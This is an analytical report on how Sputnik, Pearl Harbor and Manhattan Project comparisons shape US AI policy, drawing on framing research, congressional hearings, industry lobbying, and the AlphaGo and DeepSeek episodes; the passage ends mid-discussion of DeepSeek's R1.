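# Sputnik, Pearl Harbor and Manhattan Project Comparisons in AI Policy, and What They Have Changed

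## The three events and what each comparison claims

Since about 2016, American politicians, officials and company heads have compared artificial intelligence (AI) to the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The comparisons appear in congressional hearings, strategy documents and speeches. The people who make them usually want something, such as money for research or a faster programme under government direction. It is harder to tell whether the comparisons helped them get it. Critics say the comparisons may also have weakened safety rules and alarmed China.

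Two official bodies come up throughout this report. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and the commission published its final report in 2021. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress and reports every year. In 2024 it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites both as signs that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over many others.

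### Metaphor, analogy, frame, securitization

Chinese AI companies have been competing to cut costs and find customers. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this competition "the hundred model war". The metaphor makes commercial competition vivid by describing it as a war, but it does not refer to a past event and is not a prediction.

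A historical analogy claims that a present situation resembles a named past event closely enough to show what will happen or what to do. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap and capable models in January 2025, some commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", meaning that China was leapfrogging the United States. Huw Roberts disputed this on the facts in his RUSI commentary, pointing out that American companies could copy DeepSeek's methods and still had more computing power. Gural's *Is This Another Munich?* explains the reasoning behind such analogies, which is that if two events are alike in one respect, they may be alike in many others. This reasoning can fail because one similarity doesn't guarantee others. The scholar Yuen Foong Khong called it analogical explanation, and The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* observes that it has the same weaknesses whether someone is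 choosing a place for a date or deciding to invade Iraq.

A frame presents an issue by selecting some aspects of it and making them prominent, which promotes a view of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it and what to do (Entman, 1993, *Framing*). Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news, which presented a civil war abroad as a problem, communist rebels as its cause and American support for the other side as its cure. Researchers at CSET, a centre for security and technology policy at Georgetown University, have studied what they call the competition frame, which covers any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors. Within this frame, a new Chinese model counts as a gain for a rival, though it could also count as a cheaper product for American customers or a published result for American engineers to build on.

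A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents, and even a lively debate may cover only similar remedies. Entman recalls that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news presented two options, immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war, and hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

Securitization, a concept from the Copenhagen School of international relations scholars, means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Someone with authority declares the threat, which the theory calls a securitizing move. The move succeeds only if legislators, voters or other listeners accept it and tolerate the unusual measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a success of this kind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same process in domestic regulation, where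 a choice among several legitimate policies becomes a yes-or-no question about the nation's survival once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security.

Governments that agree on a threat can still choose different measures against it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which words appear together in official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with robustness and reliability in the American texts, health in the European ones, and stability in the Chinese ones. All three governments treated AI as a source of danger but wrote quite different kinds of rules, so policy should not be inferred directly from rhetoric. However, the study covers laws, orders and strategies, and the language of emergency is probably more common in speeches.

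### What happened

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, a ball 58 centimetres across that circled the Earth in about 98 minutes. NASA's *The Dawn of the Space Age* says that the launch surprised the American public, and that people feared a country able to orbit satellites could also send nuclear missiles to the United States. The White House had announced plans for an American satellite in July 1955. The first one to reach orbit, Explorer 1, was launched on 31 January 1958, months before Congress created NASA.

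On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. The attack killed 2,403 Americans, according to the National WWII Museum (2017). Japan wanted to stop the fleet from interfering with its military operations, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library, but the attack brought the United States into the war. American officials had missed several warning signs. The journalist Patrick Kiger lists among them an intercepted message asking about berths in the harbour and a radar sighting of approaching aircraft that morning.

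The Manhattan Project grew out of fear that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that nuclear chain reactions might lead to powerful bombs and that German physicists were doing uranium research, according to the Department of Energy. The US Army took charge in 1942 and built secret sites at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos. In August 1945 the United States dropped two of the resulting bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A 1946 law moved the programme from military to civilian control, and a new Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947.

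### Premises and remedies

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials how to use history, recommended listing the likenesses and differences whenever somebody brings up an analogy. According to War on the Rocks, May thought a group that couldn't find at least three of each should keep talking. Here is such a list for the three comparisons, with the remedy added because speakers generally make the comparison to argue for one.

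| Comparison | Claim about the present | Remedy that follows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | We are behind, and a rival has just proved it | Spend on research and educate more scientists and engineers | One visible feat is weak evidence of overall strength; the side that looks behind may have similar work under way; a lead can also slip away slowly |
| Pearl Harbor | An enemy will attack us without warning | Watch for signs and prepare defences | There were warnings in 1941, and officials missed them; serious harm from AI could come from an accident, with no enemy at all |
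| Manhattan Project | One decisive weapon is possible, and the side that builds it first will prevail | Centralise the work, keep it secret and hurry | Germany had already decided against a crash programme; AI has many uses besides weapons; private companies pay for it and sell it to the public |

The Sputnik comparison depends on the rival actually being ahead. In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles, a supposed lead known as the "missile gap". A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four such missiles, against about forty American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) retells this story with AI in mind. It shows that people can be sincerely alarmed by a lead that doesn't exist. Roberts raises the opposite risk in the RUSI piece. China might gain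 by using low-cost AI throughout its economy, and American policymakers would then discover only gradually that they had backed the wrong approach. People expecting a sudden shock like Sputnik could overlook such a gradual change.

Of the three comparisons, Pearl Harbor is the least tied to building AI faster. Someone who expects a surprise attack can ask for better security, more intelligence officers or stricter tests of new models while also wanting AI development to slow down. The comparison's weak point is its assumption that an attack is inevitable. Lawson (2026), a critic of thirty years of such warnings about cyberattacks, describes in *The Day After 2* a standard script in which catastrophe is certain and only its aftermath, or the fear of it, will move Washington to act. The deaths at Pearl Harbor make that script much more persuasive, but they are not evidence of how likely an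 attack on the power grid is next year.

The Manhattan comparison is used to justify the largest demands, and its premises have drawn the most criticism. Hitler decided against a rush to build the bomb in June 1942, because advisers expected it to take three or four years and the war needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans were therefore racing a country that was no longer competing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article says the project's scientists were right to press ahead given how little intelligence they had about the German programme, but that better intelligence might have delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons.

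AI also differs from the Manhattan Project in its financing. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas private investors have now staked enormous sums on AI. Tooze also sees the comparison as consoling, because people who invoke the project tend to say less about Hiroshima. Gibbons points out that the head of an AI company can decide to release a powerful model to the public, and that the history of the bomb has no equivalent.

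In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang prefer to compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, as a source of national power that could also cause mass destruction. They think other comparisons are useful starting points but miss how grave AI is for national security. They also write that companies are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects". This is awkward for anyone who wants to repeat the original project, because several rival companies are close to the opposite of one secret programme under the army.

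The history of the bomb can also be used to argue for policies other than haste. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some discuss the proposals of the late 1940s to place atomic energy under international control. Others study why those proposals failed, or how Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of Los Alamos. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, for example by showing that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This seems right, and it means that comparing AI to the bomb does not by itself determine which policy to adopt. Speakers can cite the Manhattan Project of 1942 to support a crash programme, or the control proposals of 1946 to support an international agency.

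### Space race, arms race, war

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between countries or companies that one side will win. Speakers switch freely between three versions of it, although each implies that something different is at stake.

A space race is a contest for prestige. Its stages, such as the first satellite or the first person on the Moon, are public and easy to recognise, and the loser suffers mainly in reputation. In a study included in Hatz's review, Joslyn Barnhart uses the American-Soviet case to argue that prestige may also be driving the rivalry between the United States and China over AI.

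An arms race is the military version, in which two states build weapons because each fears the other's. It has no finishing line, and both states may end up less safe than when they started. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity rather than a single kind of weapon, but accept that an arms race in military uses of AI could occur. CSET's practical objection is that talk of an arms race makes it harder to see which applications deserve priority and could lead governments to neglect safety. Critics tend to overlook one merit of the term, which is that it brings arms control to mind, since states have negotiated limits on arms.

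War is organised violence, and in wartime governments take powers they would not have in peace. People who call companies' competition for customers a war are using a metaphor, but those who apply the word to a government's policy may be starting to ask for such powers.

The historical events make the comparisons easy to mix. Sputnik opened a race for prestige and also fed fears about missiles, and the Manhattan Project was a wartime weapons programme whose founders believed they were in a race. The Department of Energy combined these ideas in a post on X, reproduced in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." It is not obvious what winning would mean here, since a country can win a race to a date or a war against an enemy, but a project can only succeed or fail.

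### Three causal checks

A new policy that follows an alarming speech was not necessarily caused by it. Entman cautioned that a frame can appear in a text without influencing the audience. Any claim that this language raised spending, or weakened a safety commitment (a rule, law or public promise that requires testing, restraint or disclosure), therefore needs evidence that the change came after the language, that the people who made the decision gave that reason for it, and that it would not have happened anyway.

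In an invented example, a science minister warns parliament in March that the country faces its own Sputnik in AI. In October, parliament doubles the AI research budget from one billion to two, and several members quote the speech as they vote. A spending plan from two years earlier had already set that year's budget at two billion, so the speech did not increase it, even though the timing and the members' stated reasons suggest that it did. The speech may have prevented a cut, but that claim would need evidence that a cut was likely.

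The last question is always the hardest because, as the philosopher Toby Ord remarks in a line Hatz cites, history offers no direct counterfactuals. The best substitutes for seeing what would have happened without the alarm are plans and budgets that predate it, and comparisons with agencies or countries where nobody raised it. Sometimes the alarm explains only part of the outcome. The United States had been planning a satellite since 1955, so it would very likely have launched one without any panic over Sputnik. But according to NASA, the Defense Department approved money for a second satellite project, Explorer, in response to the political uproar, and Explorer reached orbit first.

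## Who uses this language, where and for what purpose

Researchers at CSET have twice tried to count how often the press describes AI development as a race. Both studies count all competition framing together, so a "Sputnik moment" counts the same as a "battle for talent". They can show how common race framing was up to 2020, but not how often anyone compared AI to Sputnik. Neither includes Pearl Harbor or the Manhattan Project in its examples of competition wording.

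### Counting the competition frame

The earlier study covered more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. It classified each use of the frame by purpose, as motivation (arguing for changing the status quo), explanation (describing the state of the world) or critique (attacking the frame itself). For example, a general who asks for money because China is ahead is using the frame as motivation, while a reporter who writes that two countries are competing is using it as explanation.

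Explanation was the most common purpose, although motivation and critique grew as a share. Motivation and critique were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion and analysis as well as news, than in Reuters, so the result depends partly on which outlets the researchers chose. In the United States, the people who most often used the frame to motivate came from technology companies, which sell AI to the government; the Senate, which votes on funding for it; and the Defense Department, which buys it.

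In *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI, of which 3,207 used at least one of four frames.

| Frame | What it predicts | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
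| World Without Work | Machines replacing workers | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | Higher productivity and great wealth | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that select targets without human supervision | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

The number of articles using the competition frame rose, but the frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015. About 43 per cent of its nine-year total fell in 2020, when journalists were also writing far more about AI. As a share of articles mentioning AI, the frame was more common in 2020 than in 2012, but it declined after 2015 and then levelled off. Its 1.3 per cent share in 2020 was about the same as its average for the whole period. The earlier study found the same peak. The counts show how often newspaper readers came across talk of an AI race, but the share is the better guide to whether journalists had come to see AI mainly as a race, and on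 that measure they had not.

CSET's earlier study took the falling share as a sign that reporting had become more diverse and sophisticated. Its later paper, *Contending Frames*, took the frame's persistence in general-interest outlets as a sign that those outlets were converging on it. Convergence seems too strong a word, because almost 99 per cent of AI articles in 2020 did not use the frame.

PR Newswire, which companies pay to distribute their press releases, was the largest source of competition language, with 380 of the 1,702 uses. Two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, bring the total to 509, or 30 per cent. But the three services also supplied about 43 per cent of all the articles that mentioned AI, so press releases used the language less often than the rest of the sample did. The study's figures imply that roughly one in 90 of PR Newswire's items on AI used it, compared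 with about one in 35 of the articles in The New York Times.

Many of those press releases probably had nothing to do with China. The search looked for a mention of AI within 20 characters (three or four words) of terms such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" and "strategic advantage". A software company's press release saying that "AI gives retailers a strategic advantage" would count as an instance of the competition frame, just like a general's warning about an arms race. Imbrie and colleagues acknowledge that the frame covers business competition as well as geopolitics, and these articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation. They suggest that later researchers separate rivalry between states from companies' competition for talent.

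The search also missed many relevant articles. The researchers read 250 of the roughly 122,000 articles in which it had found no frame and judged that six did contain one. At that rate, the search would have missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as it found, though a sample of 250 is too small to make that figure firm. The database also lacked The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, which people in Washington read closely.

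No count of AI race language after 2020 has turned up, either for the press or for congressional transcripts. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which analyses millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI, notes that the large-scale study of such discourse "remains relatively small". *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news stories about AI emphasise caution more strongly than innovation or collaboration, which would be unexpected if enthusiasm for a race dominated the coverage. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) uses a language model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents and dates Washington's lasting turn to hostility to March 2018, but it covers the rivalry in general, not AI. American politicians very likely talk about an AI race more than they did in 2020, but the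 evidence consists of examples.

### Ten years of hearings

Many of the examples come from congressional hearings. Senator Ted Cruz opened the Senate's first hearing on AI, in November 2016, by warning against "ceding leadership" in the technology to "China, Russia and other foreign governments". Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) treats this as an early case of race framing. The sentence it quotes contains neither the word "race" nor any of the search terms Imbrie and colleagues list, so a keyword search could easily have missed it.

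Cruz spoke some months before China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing the race to that announcement. The share of press coverage that framed AI as a competition had already peaked two years earlier, which suggests that much of this early race language was about something other than China, perhaps rivalry among companies.

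In 2018 the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Unlike Cruz, who had used China as a reason for the government to pay attention to AI, Zuckerberg was using it to argue against restrictions on American companies.

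China could also serve as an example of bad regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the beliefs that senators and industry witnesses shared. In one of its examples, Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, cautions senators against adopting China's state-driven approach, an argument that would work just as well if China were far behind in AI.

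By 2025 the race had become the official subject of hearings. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft were among four executives who appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee in May. Cruz, by then the committee's chairman, argued in a passage cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed with little of this. In her opening statement, reproduced in the committee's *Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership in AI Technology and Exports*, she asked for policies "so that our open AI standard wins the day". In June the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", took the need for victory as its premise.

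In January 2026 Blake Moore, a Republican congressman, complained to a House subcommittee about how often the phrase was repeated. "I worry to some degree that we just keep saying it", he said, and asked what strategies lay behind the words. His colleagues had several different strategies. According to Roll Call, Brett Guthrie spoke of an AI arms race while his committee considered a bill that would let the president waive some environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Andy Barr said the country was close to losing because China was building coal-fired power plants, and he wanted more American coal. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, cited the race when he attacked the Trump administration for allowing the sale of some less advanced AI chips to China.

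The pattern continued in congressional hearings in June. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reports that the Republican senator Jim Banks told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that no contest mattered more to America's future than beating China in AI. IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reports that lawmakers promoted bipartisan bills to tighten controls on chip exports, while several Republicans argued that restricting American companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors. Later that month, witnesses told the House China committee that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). On 30 June Kathy Castor, a Democrat, told another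 House committee that China had overtaken the United States in research spending while the administration had cancelled or frozen more than 7,800 research grants. Witnesses at the same hearing complained about more than 1,700 state AI bills, according to Magnier's *US must innovate faster to counter China’s tech rise, lawmakers told* (2026).

These speakers agree that the United States must stay ahead of China, but their proposals range from coal and research grants to export controls and fewer rules. Their shared premise cannot settle which of these is right. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, made a similar point in an interview with Roll Call, saying that people use the story of the race "to unlock" policies that ought to stand on their own merits.

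The clearest case came on 3 December 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. The senators wanted to know how Nvidia's chips had reached China despite American export controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the chairman, Tim Scott, saying, "Losing this race is not an option." In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote, "America must win the global AI competition." But Scott wanted to keep advanced chips out of China permanently, whereas the first of Huang's principles was that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, called for reining in "unlimited development" of AI and also attacked Nvidia for putting national security at risk through its sales to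 China, two positions that people often assume to be opposites.

### Interest and belief

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues that much of the industry promotes the race because it is good for business. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had previously told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI sells to the Pentagon and won a $249 million deal in 2022. Palantir, a software company whose chief executive has said that either America or its adversaries will own AI, won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion.

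Companies use this language to seek favourable policies as well as contracts. OpenAI's 2025 submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, increase government use of AI, and relax copyright restrictions on training data. Similar arguments had appeared earlier. Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", and opponents of the California safety bill SB 1047 warned in 2024 that it would help China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

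This is good evidence that companies find the language useful, but weaker evidence that they gained anything from it, because the Pentagon might have bought Palantir's software without any talk of China. It is also little help in judging whether the speakers believe what they say, and Transformer acknowledges that some do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Those investments could reflect self-interest, but someone who sincerely believed the essay would also have good reason to make them.

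Private conversations provide better evidence of sincerity. Axios reported in January 2025 that all its background conversations with President Biden's senior officials came back to China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the report as saying that these officials were "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from winning. If an official used the race merely as a slogan, we would expect them to talk about it less in private. Sincere officials may still have learned the idea from industry. According to Transformer, a cluster of technology leaders, foundations and research centres, including CSET, shaped the Biden administration's views. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supported CSET. CSET, which warned against talk of an arms race, thus belonged to the same network as people who worked to keep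 China from getting ahead.

Commercial interest can also lead a company to play down the rivalry. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and has called export controls "misguided". American Compass, a conservative think tank, complains that executives who "promote China as a partner" have reshaped American policy, and quotes Huang as saying that "China hawk" should be a "badge of shame". But Huang has also used race language, both before the Senate and elsewhere. Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser, told a House committee that Huang had said to the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race", and had soon revised this to say China was "nanoseconds behind". A company's interests seem to predict which policy it recommends better than whether it talks about a race.

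Defenders of the language reply that the rivalry is real, regardless of who benefits from describing it. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has called the contest between democratic and autocratic AI "very real and very serious", as Cheddar's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* reports. Lehane has an obvious commercial interest, but others with less of one say the same. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that advanced chips could strengthen China's military and help Chinese companies compete abroad. Pottinger considers the shortage of such chips the main thing preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI. Defenders can also point to smuggling as evidence that buyers in China badly want the chips. Huang admitted in December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according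 to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

Critics can accept all of this, because they mainly dispute a narrower claim, that China is racing the United States to artificial superintelligence and lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind Transformer's article, as saying that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of this story. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 does say that China will explore paths to general AI, so the government has not ruled out the goal. But China's demand for chips does not show whether it is pursuing AGI or ordinary commercial AI, because chips are useful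 for both.

American companies are more open about the goal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing each other towards superintelligence", meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he says they plan to automate AI research itself, and guesses that the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 is about 50 per cent. CSET's researchers would probably have coded both this testimony and Wang's advertisement as motivation, although Wang wanted the country to go faster and Kokotajlo was warning about the companies' speed.

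## Sputnik comparisons, from AlphaGo to DeepSeek and after

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game played in China for thousands of years. More than 280 million people in China watched, according to an account by the investor Kai-Fu Lee published by the Asia Society. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's best player, and the Chinese government blocked live coverage of the defeat. On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan that aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing a trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Popular accounts describe AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment" and the plan as China's response.

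### What Chinese advisers said about AlphaGo

Much of the story goes back to one article in The New York Times, whose reporter spoke to two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. Other accounts rely on the same two professors but differ in how strong a claim they attribute to them. Quartz reported that same month that, according to the professors, the Go defeats had played a role in the plan's ambitions. Two weeks after the plan came out, an article on the website of CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, reported them as saying that the games "galvanized" China's politicians. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) credits them with the phrase "Sputnik moment" and with the claim that officials immediately reconsidered their AI strategy.

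Chinese planning documents suggest a slower process. Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, calls it a myth that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan. In May 2016 four government agencies issued a three-year AI plan that aimed for a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. Its opening lines, in CSET's translation, describe it as a way to carry out a 2015 State Council document on using the internet throughout the economy. The agencies published the plan about ten weeks after Lee Sedol's defeat, so they had probably started work on it before the match.

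In July 2016 the Chinese government announced 15 scientific "megaprojects" to run until 2030, none of them on AI. It added AI as the sixteenth in February 2017, on a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering called "Artificial Intelligence 2.0". If AlphaGo had made officials rethink their strategy immediately, they would probably have put AI on the list four months later. The February addition fits better with a gradual change of mind, to which AlphaGo may well have contributed.

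The engineers who argued for AI 2.0 in 2016 cited AlphaGo as a notable breakthrough, but they put more weight on the spread of the internet, sensors and big data, and on demand from Chinese cities and factories. A member of their academy, Pan Yunhe, headed the 27-member committee that the science ministry set up in November 2017 to advise on the plan, according to CSET.

The analysts who translated the plan into English explained it without mentioning AlphaGo. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) attributes the plan to a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. The ministry tied AI to nearly all its other programmes and was to get a new office to promote the plan. Rogier Creemers, who wrote the first part of the analysis, thought the plan was "not a moonshot" because it had no single clear goal, and compared it to a child's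 list for Santa. In this reading, the Chinese government was mainly worried about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country.

The best evidence that AlphaGo impressed Chinese officials comes from the armed forces. Several months after the match, a publication from the joint operations centre of China's Central Military Commission argued that AlphaGo had shown AI's "enormous potential" in combat command. Gregory Allen, an American analyst who met Chinese officials and military researchers on four trips in 2018, cites it in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). The publication concerns warfare, however, and not the civilian plan.

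AlphaGo passes the first causal check, since the plan came after the match. On the second, whether decision-makers gave AlphaGo as their reason, the only evidence comes from two anonymous advisers. The third weakens the popular story, because China was already making AI plans and would very likely have produced a national one without the match. AlphaGo probably brought the plan forward or gave it a higher rank.

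Later writers disagree about which AlphaGo match was the Sputnik moment. The Belfer Center at Harvard chose the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, while a review in the Star Tribune gave the date as 27 May 2017, when Ke Jie lost his last game against AlphaGo. Kai-Fu Lee, whose 2018 book *AI Superpowers* did much to make the comparison famous, points out that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. But the defeat is a poor explanation for the plan, because AI had become a megaproject three months before that match began. Kai-Fu Lee also concedes that the excitement in China in 2016 "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik.

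### American writers turn the comparison around

American writers soon presented China's response to its supposed shock as a shock for the United States. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) repeated the Sputnik claim from The New York Times and reported that China planned to catch up with American AI research by 2020. Nothing in that plan amounted to a declaration of war, and by aiming to catch up in three years, China acknowledged that it was behind.

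Later in 2017, Gregory Allen gave a more careful version of the comparison in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank. He wrote that Sputnik frightened Americans into action because it showed them both that they were behind in rocketry and that rocketry was a critical technology. These two conditions can serve as a test for any later "Sputnik moment", and Allen thought AlphaGo met both for China.

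By Allen's own account, it did not meet the first for the United States, since China was still behind overall. Allen nevertheless wanted a surge of "focus and funding" like the one that followed Sputnik, while the Trump administration was proposing to cut the National Science Foundation's AI budget by 10 per cent. Allen suspected that Americans would need a shock to change course, but warned that "if the United States waits for one it will likely be too late". This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it rests on a forecast that China will overtake the United States, whereas Americans in 1957 were reacting to something that had already happened. Allen also made the forecast look more urgent by giving China's target date for leading the world as 2025, five years earlier than the date in the plan.

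Ding tried to measure the gap in 2018 with an index of each country's share of the world's AI capabilities, based on chips, data, research and commercial activity. The United States scored 33 and China 17. China led only in access to data, which would have had to count for more than four times as much as each of the other factors for the two countries to tie. Ding called the index a first-cut estimate, but it could be off by a good deal and the United States would still be ahead.

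In July 2018, The Diplomat's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* asked in its subtitle whether the revolution was "a Sputnik Moment for the West". By then, according to Allen's 2019 report, China's leaders believed that their country was already among the top countries in AI. A study from Tsinghua University in Beijing described a race of "two giants", but also identified Chinese weaknesses in hardware, algorithms and top talent. If AlphaGo was China's Sputnik, the Chinese recovered their confidence in only about two years.

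### DeepSeek and the stock market

DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek published the weights of both models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone could download, run or modify the models.

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted on X on Sunday 26 January that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment". Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported the remark the next morning. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent that day, cutting its market value by roughly $600 billion. According to Fortune (2025), Broadcom, another American chip company, fell more than 19 per cent, the American-listed shares of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell more than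 15 per cent, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML fell nearly 8 per cent.

Investors would very likely have sold AI-linked stocks without hearing the Sputnik comparison, though the headline of Shine's Reuters report, *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' sparks rout in AI-linked stocks*, could suggest that the comparison moved the market. Andreessen's post came before the sell-off, but DeepSeek's app had also reached the top of Apple's App Store that weekend. Investors had a commercial reason to sell, too. As Fortune (2025) explained at the time, R1 could run on less advanced chips, so customers might need fewer of Nvidia's best ones. Shares in uranium and other energy companies also fell, which makes sense if investors expected AI to use less electricity.

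The crash is weak evidence that the United States had fallen behind, because it reflected investors' expectations about profits and some of the biggest losers were not American. In *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Alice Han even expected cheaper AI to benefit large American technology companies such as Meta and Microsoft, because demand would rise as AI became more efficient.

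### Was R1 a Sputnik?

Both sides in this argument accepted that R1 was a good model and remarkably cheap. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* argues strongly for the comparison. It says that people had thought American companies were two to three years ahead, but R1 matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning at 2 per cent of the price. Han puts R1 at 27 times cheaper than o1, or about 4 per cent of its price, and says that it beat o1 on three public tests but appeared to do worse in private tests of real-world tasks.

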